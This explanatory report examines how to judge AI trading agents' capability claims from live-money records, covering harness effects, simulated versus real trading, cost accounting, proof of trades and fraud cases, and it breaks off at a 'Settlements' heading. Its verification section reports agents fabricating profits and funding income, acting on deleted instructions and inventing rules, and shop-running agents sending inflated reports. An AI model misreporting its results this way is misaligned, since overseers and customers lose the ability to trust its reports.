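# Judging AI agent capability claims from live-money track records

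## What a live-money track record is and why it is offered as evidence

A live-money track record is the dated series of results that an AI agent has produced with real money. It might list a trading account's daily returns, a shop's revenue, or the fees that clients paid for finished work. Companies that build agents, researchers, and organisers of public contests publish such records. They often offer them as evidence of ability, on the reasoning that an agent that made money must be good at the work that earned it.

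An agent consists of a model and a harness, and any money it makes is the result of both. The model, today nearly always a large language model, takes in text and produces text; on its own it cannot place an order or send an invoice. The harness is the code around the model that lets it do these things. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the harness writes the prompts, calls outside tools, tracks the task's progress and repeats the loop of reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering each step. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness more broadly, as everything except the model, including the standing instructions, the rules for passing work between models and the setting that controls how random the answers are. A trading agent's harness also contains its price feeds, position limits and order software. In Alpha Arena, a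 2025 contest, six models traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 each. The harness sent each model fresh market and account data every two to three minutes, then sent the model's answer to the exchange as an order.

Trading accounts yield the most data, because an account's value can be measured every day or even every minute. Sales records come from agents that run a business, as in Project Vend, where the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office shop. These records cover revenue, costs and stock, and may come from only one shop. Records of paid tasks come from agents that do jobs a client might otherwise give a freelancer, and they show how many jobs the client accepted and the fees earned.

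### Live money, paper trading and backtests

An operator may have several sets of results for the same agent, and any of them can end up in a headline. In live-money trading, the agent buys at a price a real seller accepted and pays real fees. In paper trading, the prices are current but the money is pretend, and software sets the price for each simulated trade. A backtest runs the agent over past data. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a simulated million yuan each to trade Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026, and filled every order at the next day's opening price. Running one model through those 548 trading days three times took six to twelve hours. A live test of the same length takes more than two years, which largely explains why backtests are so common.

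*Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1's account of its Alpha Arena contest, makes the case for live trading despite its higher cost. Nof1 considers paper trading a useful baseline, but one that misses the difficulties of execution and adverse selection. Adverse selection means that an order tends to go through just when a better-informed trader is glad to take the other side, and simulations rarely include such traders.

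A trading result called "live" may come from real money or from simulated money traded at live prices. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a platform named the "DXAP live alpha", which ran from June to August 2026. It used live prices, but most of its accounts were paper accounts of $10,000, alongside a small amount of real capital.

Reports of real trading can also include simulated results. In August 2026, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) reported the bank's decision under a headline which added that Claude had beaten human traders 76 per cent of the time in one test. That figure came from a game in which Elm Wealth, an investment firm, showed four models old front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* and had them bet on the market's reaction over roughly 200 sessions. The game did not involve the bank's customers.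 Elm also found that the models bet far too much, with stock positions averaging 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, a fall of a little over 8 per cent wipes out the account, however often the agent has guessed the direction correctly.

### The vocabulary of returns

An example account can illustrate most of the finance terms used to discuss trading records. The account starts a month with $10,000 and ends it with $10,600. Its *return*, the gain divided by the starting value, is 6 per cent. The *benchmark return* is what a simple alternative with similar risk earned over the same days. If that alternative is an index fund that rose by 4 per cent, the benchmark return is 4 per cent.

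*Exposure*, or beta, measures how far the account moves with the market, or with a known style of investing such as buying volatile stocks. An account with an exposure of 1.25 typically rises or falls 1.25 per cent when the index rises or falls 1 per cent. With the market up 4 per cent, that exposure accounts for 5 points of the month's 6 per cent return. The remaining 1 point is the *excess return*, or alpha. (This calculation ignores interest on cash, which is small over a month.) The account beat the index by 2 points, and half of that came from carrying more market risk than the index fund did.

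The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of returns, which measures how widely returns vary around their average. An average of 0.1 per cent a day above cash, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, gives a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1. Traders usually quote the annual ratio, which they get by multiplying the daily ratio by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. The same account has an annual ratio of about 1.6, so a Sharpe ratio quoted without its period is close to useless. The ratio can also be calculated from excess returns, and it then measures the return that market exposure cannot explain, relative to how much that return varies.

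A *basis point* is a hundredth of a per cent. Zhu and colleagues' simulator charges 5 basis points to buy and 15 to sell, so buying and then selling 10,000 yuan of stock costs 20 yuan. An agent that did this with its whole account every day would pay about 12 per cent of the account in charges over 60 days.

### Why people turned to money as a test

The usual way to measure a model is to give it a fixed set of questions with known answers. Once the questions are on the internet, they end up in the text used to train later models, and a high score may then reflect memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a prominent case, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had used for a year and a half to report progress. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original human fix or the exact wording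 of the problem for some of the tasks. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that one of its models had often failed and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, which meant that correct answers could be marked wrong. The company stopped reporting scores on the test.

Future prices cannot leak to a model because they do not exist yet, but past prices can, so a backtest does not solve the problem. When Zhu and colleagues gave a model price data with the stock's ticker visible, it recommended buying more of a "defensive blue-chip". When they supplied the same numbers with the ticker hidden, it declined to trade in all 25 trials, so the name had prompted the recommendation.

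This argument supports testing agents on future events, though, and trading real money is only one way to do that. *FinDeepForecast* (2026) gets the same protection by asking models financial questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Trading real money also exposes agents to fees, orders that fail to go through, and opponents who profit from their mistakes. Profit can also be measured without a judge. Yuan and Xu (2026), in *TraderBench*, object that using language models as judges brings uncontrolled variation into the scores, and they score trading on realised performance instead, though in simulated markets. This removes the variation caused by the judge but not the variation caused by the market, which may well be larger.

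*AlphaForgeBench* (2026) objects that a live result is specific to the weeks in which it happened and that nobody can replicate it. Language models make this problem worse because they can produce drastically different trades from one run to the next, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Researchers can give an old exam again, but they can't rerun last October's market to see whether the winner would win again, so a single live run is weak evidence.

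Profit is easy to understand, which may be what matters most to the public. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, built a proposal on this in July 2023. The old Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, thought that models had passed it or nearly passed it, and that this had revealed little about what they could do. He proposed instead telling an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person would still give approval at various points, open the bank account and sign. Suleyman thought something like this could be "as little as two years away". In January 2026, when he was head of AI at Microsoft, he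 still named it as the next milestone to watch for. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, quotes a version in which the agent must do it legally.

The proposal gives a vivid picture of a capable agent, but it leaves much of the test undefined. Making $1 million could mean sales or profit, and a shop can reach $1 million in sales while losing money. Suleyman set no limit on the number of attempts, so one success among a thousand agents would count as a pass under his wording. He also named no comparison, such as what a competent human seller would have made with the same stake in the same months.

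### Who relies on such records now

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports that by mid-2026, agents routinely held and moved real money in public markets, and researchers judged them largely by their rank on a profit leaderboard after hours or days of trading. Ordinary investors also started using agents that year, when brokerages began to give agents access to customers' accounts.

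On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026), an American brokerage popular with small investors, began letting customers connect their own AI agent to a separate account, at first for shares only. Its suggested uses included backtesting a strategy and then deploying it. Robinhood states in the small print that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. A customer choosing between agents must therefore look elsewhere for assurance, most obviously to whatever record the agent's operator publishes.

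In September Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app and said that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agent trading. Press coverage can quickly change the meaning of such figures. The company wrote that agents "use Robinhood's tools" almost 30 million times a day, which could include looking up a share price without buying anything. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. Roberts also reported that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but the company had said the agents would come "soon" to eligible customers in the United States.

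Scalable Capital (2026), a Munich bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 25 August, but clients must approve each trade. Interactive Brokers requires the same approval in a tool that connects accounts to Claude, according to The Daily Upside. Robinhood's built-in agents also require it by default, though customers can switch it off. A track record from an account with trade approval therefore partly reflects the customer's decisions as well as the agent's.

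Firms disagree on how much to promise. Erik Podzuweit, Scalable's co-chief executive, hopes that AI will bring customers better average returns but concedes that this has yet to be shown, according to The Next Web's *Scalable Capital connects €60bn of client assets to outside AI assistants*. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*, an article about Robinhood's launch, claims that there are already "several empirical examples of Agentic Trading beating the markets" and cites a research draft's annual return as evidence.

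### From profit to capability

Suppose an operator announces that its agent made 84 per cent in 60 trading days. The example is invented, but many real claims take this form. The operator added up the daily returns without compounding them, so the agent averaged 1.4 per cent a day. (With compounding, two days of 10 per cent give 21 per cent rather than 20.) The operator presents the result to the public as evidence that the agent is a capable trader.

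An agent that made money may be capable, but other explanations could each account for the same profit. Several can be true of one record at once, and a capable agent may have benefited from all of them.

- The figures may be false, because the operator left out fees, counted paper profits as real ones or made the numbers up.
- Failures may be missing, because the operator, or the platform, ran other agents that lost money and dropped them from view.
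- The market may have risen steeply while the agent held a lot of it, perhaps with borrowed money, in which case an index fund bought on the same terms would have done as well.
- The agent may have been lucky, a possibility that Nof1 raised about early successes in its own contest.
- The operator may have tried hundreds of prompts and settings and announced the best, which would look impressive even if none of them had any skill.
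- People or the harness may have done the work that the headline credits to the model, for instance by vetoing bad trades or by selling automatically once a loss reached a set limit.

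## Pinning down the claim: which system, and which capability

The invented claim is that an agent made 84 per cent in 60 trading days and is therefore a capable trader. Nobody can test this claim as stated, because it omits the model, the harness, the market, the dates, the starting capital, any help from people, and a benchmark for the return. "Capable trader" is even vaguer, since it could mean that the agent predicts prices well, controls risk well, or just made money once. If the agent loses money next month, these gaps also let the operator reply that the market was unusual or that the claim concerned an earlier version.

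### What the name of an agent covers

A name like "Claude" can refer to different models, even within one report. Elm Wealth ran two Claude models in the newspaper game described earlier, which it reported in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026). The basic "Claude" was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which called the market's direction correctly 60.7 per cent of the time and placed stock bets averaging 10.8 times its capital. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 67.9 per cent of the time and bet about half as much. Some providers also use an undated name for whichever version is current, so the model behind the name can change partway through a record.

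The model may even have played no part in the result. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two analysts built on Claude Haiku 4.5 read news and economic indicators, and a rule-based program turns their reports into a portfolio. The system's paper-trading account gained 34.5 per cent between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4 per cent. Throughout that period, however, the account ran on fallbacks, the fixed rules that take over when a model gives no usable answer. Jia and colleagues state that the account's returns do not measure trading directed by a language model, but a reader who saw only a diagram of the system and the 34.5 per cent gain would probably have credited Claude.

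They also simulated the same months with the analysts switched on. Three versions of the system, one of which never called a model, finished with gains between 55.5 and 58.7 per cent. In the best of the three, the model decided how much cash to hold, and a rule that always held 5 per cent in cash did nearly as well. The live account's trading rules changed during the run. Early versions could borrow and later ones could not, so no single version produced the 34.5 per cent.

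People can supply part of the result too. According to Hong, a Scalable Capital customer might ask the assistant to find shares that have fallen several months in a row, watch them and prepare an order. The customer then supplies both the strategy and the approval. People can also do routine work, such as restocking the shelves in Project Vend. A claim should state who chose the strategy, who could block a decision and how often anyone stepped in.

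### Why a result belongs to the whole system

Changing any part of the harness can change the result, even with the same model. The best measurements of this come from benchmarks, because a researcher can repeat the same tasks with one part swapped.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on general-assistant tasks that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Excluding runs affected by a software defect, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher on the harder tasks in its best harness than in its worst, which was the largest gap. With those runs counted as failures, the gap was 14 points, and for GPT-5.5 it was only 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not follow that pattern.

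Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. Each model came first in one harness, though once by only half a point. By their calculation, the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model. However, they chose models that were close together on a public leaderboard, which keeps the model's share of the variance small.

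The choice of model matters much more when the models are further apart. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) cites a harness in which replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Claude Opus 4 raised the score on programming tasks from 49.0 to 73.2 per cent. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) estimates both effects from entries on a programming leaderboard and finds a range of 37.6 points across harnesses and 47.9 across models. The harness and the model both matter, and a score from a single pairing can't show how much each contributed.

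Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, made a similar comparison in trading. Their Agent Market Arena put five models into each of four harnesses, which they call agent frameworks. From 1 August to 30 September 2025, every combination decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold each of two stocks and two cryptocurrencies, using a simulated portfolio at current prices. They concluded that changing the framework altered returns far more than changing the model. GPT-4.1, for instance, gained 40.8 per cent trading Tesla shares in one framework and lost 38.7 per cent in another over the same two months. (Anyone who simply held Tesla gained 46.9 per cent, more than any of the 20 combinations.)

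Their detailed results only partly support the conclusion. One framework, HedgeFundAgent, earned exactly the same return with all five models on every asset, including a loss of 29.15 per cent on Tesla. Qian and colleagues attribute this to its layered structure, in which 16 sub-agents report to two managers, which they think evens out differences between models. Returns that match to the second decimal place suggest a simpler explanation, that the choice of model had no effect on the trades. In another framework, TradeAgent, the model seemed to matter a great deal. Its Tesla returns ranged from a loss of 38.7 per cent with GPT-4.1 to a gain of 21.9 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each combination has only one two-month result, so luck may explain part of either pattern.

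### The DX Research Group's two fleets

A much larger record comes from the DX Research Group, or DXRG, which describes its business as building "experimental financial systems" with AI and blockchain. It built and ran both fleets it studied. Its main conclusion, that the system around the model determines how agents behave, suits a company that builds such systems. But the group also reports that neither fleet showed any skill at predicting prices, and it has retracted three of its earlier findings.

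#### The real-money fleet

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the first fleet, which traded for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Users put real ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into 3,505 accounts called vaults, each run by one agent. The agents traded 12 new memecoins, tokens with no business behind them, and paid a fee of 2.3 per cent on every swap. Users could not choose the trades, but they set five sliders for settings such as risk and trade size, and wrote instructions in ordinary language. They could also pause the agent or sell everything in an emergency. Every vault used the same version of the Qwen3 model in the same harness, and neither changed during the run.

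*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, the group's later paper, reports that 16.2 per cent of the vaults ended in profit. The median vault returned 0.492 times its stake, so its owner lost about half. Fees alone could cause a loss that large, since buying and reselling with the whole account 15 times would halve it even if prices never moved. The paper also reports that users withdrew 92 per cent of the ether they had deposited. This higher figure gives more weight to large deposits, and it can include ether that the agents never traded.

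With the model and harness fixed, the differences between vaults came from users' choices, timing and luck. Owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, ended in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Owners chose their own instructions, so those who gave specific ones may have differed in other ways too.

The prompt had a large effect on what the agents did. The group revised it 24 times before the launch. In one revision, it moved a sentence about the 2.3 per cent fee from the eighth paragraph to the first without changing the wording or the model, and the share of the agents' written reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3 to 74 per cent. In other tests, agents justified 57 per cent of their sales with rules they had made up, and rewriting the prompt cut this to 3 per cent. Nof1 also found that the models in Alpha Arena were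 sensitive to small changes in the prompt. A claim that gives the model's name but not the prompt version therefore omits something that can greatly change the agent's behaviour.

#### The mostly simulated fleet

The second fleet, the mostly paper "DXAP live alpha" described earlier, had about 100 agents trading on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, at any one time. They traded perpetuals, contracts that track a price, never expire and let traders take positions larger than their deposits. In the paper accounts, the simulator filled every order at the current price, with no slippage (the worse price a real order often gets). It also ignored the regular payments that holders of perpetuals make to one another, and closed failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would. The fleet also made 5,035 real-money trades, but the group analysed real and simulated accounts together.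 The fleet's overall results are therefore mostly paper results and should not be combined with those of the first fleet.

The agents made money on 41 per cent of their completed trades, compared with 50 per cent for a sample of the exchange's retail traders. The comparison covers only four days in August and 353 trades by agents. The true gap could be smaller, because the retail traders came from a leaderboard that may underrepresent people who lost everything and left. It could also be larger, because the simulator did not apply slippage to the agents' trades. The agents lost a total of $217,000 up to 26 July, and would still have lost $148,000 without fees.

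Users' settings largely determined how much risk these agents took. Leverage is the size of a position relative to the money behind it, and each step up on the five-level risk slider raised it by 0.425. Moving from the lowest setting to the highest added about 1.7 times the account's money to a position. The agents did not reduce leverage when prices became more volatile. Median leverage was 5 in both the calmest sixth of trades and the most volatile sixth, where prices varied more than five times as much. If an agent like this makes a large profit, much of the risk behind that profit may have come from the owner's slider setting.

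The harness also influenced what the agents bought. It showed them a list of the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most heavily traded contracts. The agents chose risers just inside the top three 1.75 times as often as those just outside it, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.49 to 2.06. Market conditions were otherwise similar on either side of the cut-off, so the display probably caused the difference. The group considers this its one clean causal result. A harness that listed five risers would presumably have led the same model to buy different contracts.

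To see whether a better model would have helped, the group replayed 416 situations from the second fleet with three models, Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7. It scored each decision by how far it fell short of the best result available at that moment. The average shortfalls ranged from 263.27 to 264.37 basis points, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The Qwen models were less consistent, however. When the group repeated a situation and did not allow the models to stay out of the market, Claude Fable 5 changed its trade in 35 per cent of cases and the Qwen models in about 90 to 95 per cent.

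All three models picked trades at about the level of chance, so their similar results don't show that they are equally good traders. The results do give the group a reason to doubt that a more expensive model would have improved the fleet's results. The replay cost $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with the Qwen model.

### Profit mixes several abilities

Profit depends on what a trader buys, how much they stake, when they close the position and how much they pay in costs. A strong performance on one of these can hide a weak one on another. In the second DXRG fleet, 43.2 per cent of positions were at least 3 per cent ahead at some point within a day, yet nearly half of those closed at a loss. Selling every position after a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain, instead of using the agents' own exits, would have improved the average result per position by 39 basis points. Poor exits therefore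 accounted for part of the losses, but an observer who saw only the losses might have concluded that the agents bought the wrong things.

In Elm Wealth's game, prediction can be judged separately from bet size. Each model started with $1 million in play money and bet on shares and government bonds over 15 past days, using newspaper front pages with mentions of market moves removed. Claude beat the human players in 76 per cent of sessions, but those players were visitors to the firm's website, who bet even more heavily than the models and went bust about a fifth of the time. Five professional traders who had played an earlier version predicted the market about as well as Claude, and most of them chose sensible bet sizes.

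Elm Wealth judged the models' bets by a standard rule that an investor's volatility should equal the Sharpe ratio divided by the investor's risk aversion. It had told the models to act for a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor, whose risk aversion is between 2 and 4. Claude's daily Sharpe ratio was about 0.3, so the rule gives a daily volatility of 7.5 to 15 per cent, whereas Claude's was 33.3 per cent. All four models could explain a closely related rule when asked to bet on a biased coin, but they did not apply the idea to shares and bonds.

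Large bets can turn good average returns into a loss. An account that gains 50 per cent one day and loses 50 per cent the next has an average daily return of zero but only 75 per cent of its money left. The growth rate is approximately the average return minus half the variance. Gemini's average return was 1 per cent a day with a standard deviation of 38.5 per cent, so the formula gives a loss of about 6.4 per cent a day. Gemini finished with less than half its starting money, despite a positive Sharpe ratio.

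The same applies to the invented claim. Its 84 per cent is a plain sum of daily returns, so it doesn't reflect how much they varied. If their standard deviation were above about 17 per cent a day, the account would probably have lost money.

The firm then told the stronger versions of the models to read its own book on bet sizing before they played. Claude's stock bets fell from 5.2 to 1.7 times its capital, and its average final wealth fell from $3.34 million to $1.37 million. For Gemini, smaller bets turned a loss of almost half its money into a gain of 30 per cent. The share of correct predictions of direction hardly changed, going from 67.9 to 65.3 per cent for Claude and from 55.3 to 57.9 per cent for Gemini. Someone ranking the models by profit would have inferred a large change in ability, when it was mostly the bet sizes that had changed. The samples are small, since every model faced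 the same 15 days, but the effect of bet size on profit follows from arithmetic.

### When the profit of the whole system is enough

Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing models requires separating the model's contribution from the harness's. They accept that for agents in use, this separation doesn't matter to customers, who buy the whole agent and care whether it makes money.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks to estimate how well rankings would hold up under new test conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems (a model plus its harness) scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding tasks did little to help the model rankings. On one web-browsing benchmark, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the score only from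 0.148 to 0.153, because most of the uncertainty came from testing so few harnesses. A trading record is unlikely to rank even complete systems this reliably, since market luck adds noise that these benchmarks don't have.

The operator's reply therefore works for a claim about a product if customers get the same product that produced the record. If the operator has since updated the model or rewritten the prompt, the old record is for a different agent. If staff blocked bad trades during the recorded period, customers need the same service. Customers' own settings also matter. Users of the first DXRG fleet all had the same model and harness, yet some made money while most lost it.

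The reply fails for a claim about a model. "Claude can trade" implies that Claude would also do well in other harnesses, and a profit in one harness is weak evidence for that. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, with everything else the same. With two of each, a trading test would run all four combinations on the same days with the same capital. If one model leads in both harnesses, that is some evidence for the claim about the model, although luck could still explain the lead. If each model leads in one harness, there is little basis for crediting the model alone. A fifth account that runs a harness on fixed rules, with no model, would help show whether the model adds anything.

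### A template for a testable claim

An operator should be able to fill in every row of this table except the result before the test begins. The last column shows what is in the invented announcement.

| Part of the claim | What to state | In the 84 per cent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The whole agent or the model alone | The agent |
| Model | Exact version, date and settings | Missing |
| Harness | Version of the prompt, tools, data feeds and limits | Missing |
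| Human help | Who sets the strategy, approves trades or steps in | Missing |
| Market | What the agent may trade, where and at what cost | Missing |
| Dates | First and last day | 60 trading days, no dates |
| Capital | Starting sum, real or simulated, and number of accounts | Missing |
| Result | Compounded return after all costs | 84 per cent, from adding up daily returns |
| Comparison | What a named alternative earned on the same days | Missing |
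| Ability | One skill, and the figure that measures it | "Capable trader" |
| Failure | A result that would prove the claim wrong | Missing |

To make the claim testable, the operator could predict that a named version of the agent, trading one real-money account without human approval of trades, will earn more after costs over 60 specified trading days than an index fund with the same market exposure. The operator would also agree in advance that the claim has failed if the account earns less than the fund.

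## Checking that the reported figures are true and complete

An operator can fill in every row of that template and still report a false result. Someone checking the 84 per cent claim has to find out whether the trades took place, whether the published figure covers all of them, and which costs the operator subtracted. Most of the evidence comes from the operator, who wants people to believe the claim, so it matters who produced each document.

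### Forms of proof, from weakest to strongest

A screenshot of a profitable account proves almost nothing, because anyone can change the figures in a web browser before taking it or use a paper-trading account, which holds no real money. Longer documents are not much harder to forge. In *SEC v. Nambiar*, a case in which AI is not the central issue, the American securities regulator, the SEC (2026), alleges that a trader sent investors false account statements, charts and spreadsheet excerpts showing high returns while he was making substantial losses.

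The *agent's own report*, such as a daily summary of its profits, is little better, because the agent may have made the figures up.

An *operator's dashboard* is a web page that displays results from the operator's own database. If it updates continuously and outsiders save copies, the operator can't easily rewrite old results unnoticed. But the operator still chooses which accounts appear and how the software calculates profit, and visitors can't tell whether the trades used real money.

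*Read-only broker access* lets a checker view the account without being able to trade. The data come from the broker and usually include every order, fee, deposit and withdrawal. The checker should ask the broker whether the account holds real money, since paper-trading accounts can look the same on screen. This access covers only the accounts the operator chooses to share. It also may not show whether a person or an agent made the decisions, because their orders can look identical.

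Anyone can check what a *public blockchain wallet* bought, when, and for how much. Its trades are recorded on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that is very hard to alter afterwards. The DX Research Group's first fleet traded this way. The record proves that the trades happened, but it can't rule out that the operator has other wallets or that a person intervened.

A wallet's public record can't rule out an offsetting bet elsewhere. Suppose an operator puts $10,000 into each of two wallets and takes a $50,000 position with each, one betting that ether will rise and the other that it will fall. If ether rises by 10 per cent, the first wallet gains 50 per cent and the second loses 50 per cent. The operator has made no money overall and has paid fees on both positions, but can now publish a wallet with a real 50 per cent gain. The losing bet could also be held in an ordinary exchange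 account, where it would never appear on a blockchain.

A *custodian's statement* comes from a separate firm, such as a bank, that holds the assets, and it is strong evidence that the money existed on a given date. The checker should get it directly from the custodian, because a copy forwarded by the operator is as easy to fake as a screenshot. The statement does not show who chose the trades or what the operator owes elsewhere, and its values for assets that rarely trade may be estimates.

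An *independent audit* can combine these checks. The auditor can confirm balances with the custodian, trace a sample of trades from the agent's logs to the broker's records, recalculate the return and look for undisclosed accounts. An audit covers only what the operator hired the auditor to check, so an ordinary audit of a company's accounts would not normally establish whether an agent or an employee picked the trades.

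Managers can also mislead auditors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) lists a case in which the SEC accuses the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising technology company, of fraud and lying to auditors. The auditor may also not exist. According to SentiSense's *SEC Charges Texas Man in $12.3M Crypto Scam Involving Fake AI Bots*, the SEC alleges that a Texas man used AI to write a letter from a fictitious auditing firm. A checker should find the auditor's contact details independently and ask the auditor whether the report is genuine.

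### Why an agent's word is not evidence

A language model writes a profit report by producing plausible text. Unless the harness supplies the figures from the broker's records, nothing ensures that they match the account. In the DX Research Group's second fleet, agents claimed income from funding payments, which holders of perpetual futures make to each other, although the simulator never paid any.

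*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* also reports fabrication in the real-money fleet, affecting 13.3 per cent of trades early on and 6.1 per cent three weeks later. Among decisions to watch the market without trading, the share stayed between 41 and 54 per cent. The paper treats agents' stored notes as part of the problem because a false or outdated note can influence later decisions. One agent took 31 of its 32 positions under deleted strategy instructions, which it was still citing three weeks after their removal.

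Records can be wrong even if the model invents nothing. In one of the group's tests, 14.9 per cent of tool calls failed even though the software carrying the messages had marked them as successful. A log that counts delivered messages as completed actions could therefore include orders that never went through.

The group's rule is to reconstruct results from executed trades and ignore the profits that agents report. The same caution applies outside trading, because agents running shops have sent inflated reports. An agent's written account can still help explain why it made a trade, once the broker's records confirm that the trade took place.

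### How accounting choices change the result

Two honest people can calculate different returns from the same trades if they subtract different costs. Readers of research papers often can't tell which costs were subtracted. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, most of them based on historical or simulated trading, and judged cost reporting in 14. The standard was a stated commission and at least one other trading cost. None of the 14 met it across all their experiments; seven gave partial information and seven gave none.

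The costs can be large enough to change the conclusion. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several model-based agents take different roles, on five stocks over one year. Costs reduced its Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22, but readers cannot reconstruct the ratio or account for every cost from the published results.

#### A gain that becomes a loss

In a hypothetical example, an account starts with $10,000 and trades cryptocurrency perpetuals for 60 days. Each position is worth about $10,000, and purchases and sales together total $1.2 million. The closed trades gained $1,000, measured at the prices on screen when the agent made its decisions. The operator announces a return of 10 per cent.

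| Item | Calculation | Amount | Result so far |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Closed trades | At on-screen prices | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Exchange fees | 5.5 basis points of $1.2 million | −$660 | +$340 |
| Slippage | 2 basis points of $1.2 million | −$240 | +$100 |
| Funding payments | $1 a day for 60 days | −$60 | +$40 |
| Open positions | Loss so far on trades not yet closed | −$150 | −$110 |
| Inference | 240 model calls at about 49 cents | −$117 | −$227 |
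| Staff | 10 hours at $30 | −$300 | −$527 |

The account lost 1.1 per cent, and the whole operation lost 5.3 per cent. The fee is the rate the DX Research Group used to make its second fleet's results comparable after the actual rate had changed twice. The inference cost, which is what the operator pays to run the model, comes from the group's replay with Claude Fable 5. At the Qwen model's price in the same replay, 240 calls would cost about $5.

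Whether to subtract the last two items depends on the claim. An operator who claims only that the agent trades well can leave them out if the announcement makes this clear, but one who claims that the agent pays for itself must subtract them, along with the value of the founder's unpaid evenings. Account size also matters. The same $117 of inference would be only about 0.01 per cent of a $1 million account, but larger orders would probably incur more slippage.

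Leaving out open positions overstates the performance of an agent that sells its winners quickly and holds on to its losers. The DX Research Group warns that a measure based only on closed positions can miss half of the positions' histories. The remedy is to value everything the agent still holds on the last day at prices it could have obtained.

#### Deposits and dates

Readers can mistake money added to an account for profit. Suppose the operator of the invented account deposits another $1,500 halfway through. The operator pays for inference and staff separately, so after the $110 trading loss the account ends with $11,390. Comparing that with the original $10,000 gives an apparent gain of 13.9 per cent.

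The standard remedy is to value the account just before each deposit or withdrawal, calculate the return for each period between them, and compound those returns. If the account had fallen to $9,800 before the deposit, it had lost 2 per cent by then. The deposit raised the balance to $11,300, which then grew to $11,390, a gain of 0.8 per cent. Compounding the two returns gives a loss of about 1.2 per cent.

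The choice of dates can distort a reported return as much as any omitted cost. The agent behind the 84 per cent claim might have traded for 90 days and lost an average of 1 per cent a day over the first 30, which the claim leaves out. Adding up all its daily returns would then give 54 per cent, or an average of 0.6 per cent a day instead of 1.4. An operator may reasonably exclude a trial period, but only by announcing the official start date before seeing any results from the official period. The end date should also be announced in advance, because an operator who can stop at any time could choose to do so after a good week.

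If the 84 per cent is before costs, the gain after costs depends heavily on the market. Buying and selling with the whole account every day would reduce it to about 72 per cent in Zhu and colleagues' simulator. In the memecoin market where the first DX Research Group fleet traded, the same trading would cost about 4.6 per cent a day, more than three times the agent's average daily gain.

### Enforcement cases over false AI claims

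US authorities have brought many cases over fabricated claims about AI performance or automation. A conviction is much stronger evidence that a claim was false than a settlement, in which the accused often neither admits nor denies the findings. A complaint or indictment contains only accusations. These cases don't show how common false claims are, because regulators pursue only some of them.

#### Convictions

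In August 2026 a federal jury convicted Japheth Dillman over a cryptocurrency fund that took nearly $1 million from more than 20 investors. According to the IRS's *Founder of cryptocurrency trading fund convicted of defrauding investors* (2026), he told them that the fund had a finished, working trading program called the "Autotrader", although he knew it did not work. He also reported significant trading profits when the trading had lost money.

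Another jury convicted Las Vegas entrepreneur Brent Kovar in the same month. Faridi (2026), in *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty In Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud*, reports that Kovar took roughly $24 million from at least 400 investors between 2017 and 2021. He had marketed his company, Profit Connect, as a cutting-edge operation that used AI software. Prosecutors called the company a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

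Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. In a separate civil case, the SEC alleged that Kubient had claimed in its share-offering documents that its AI prevented about 300 per cent more advertising fraud than competing products, and that the company had analysed no actual data to support this.

#### Settlements

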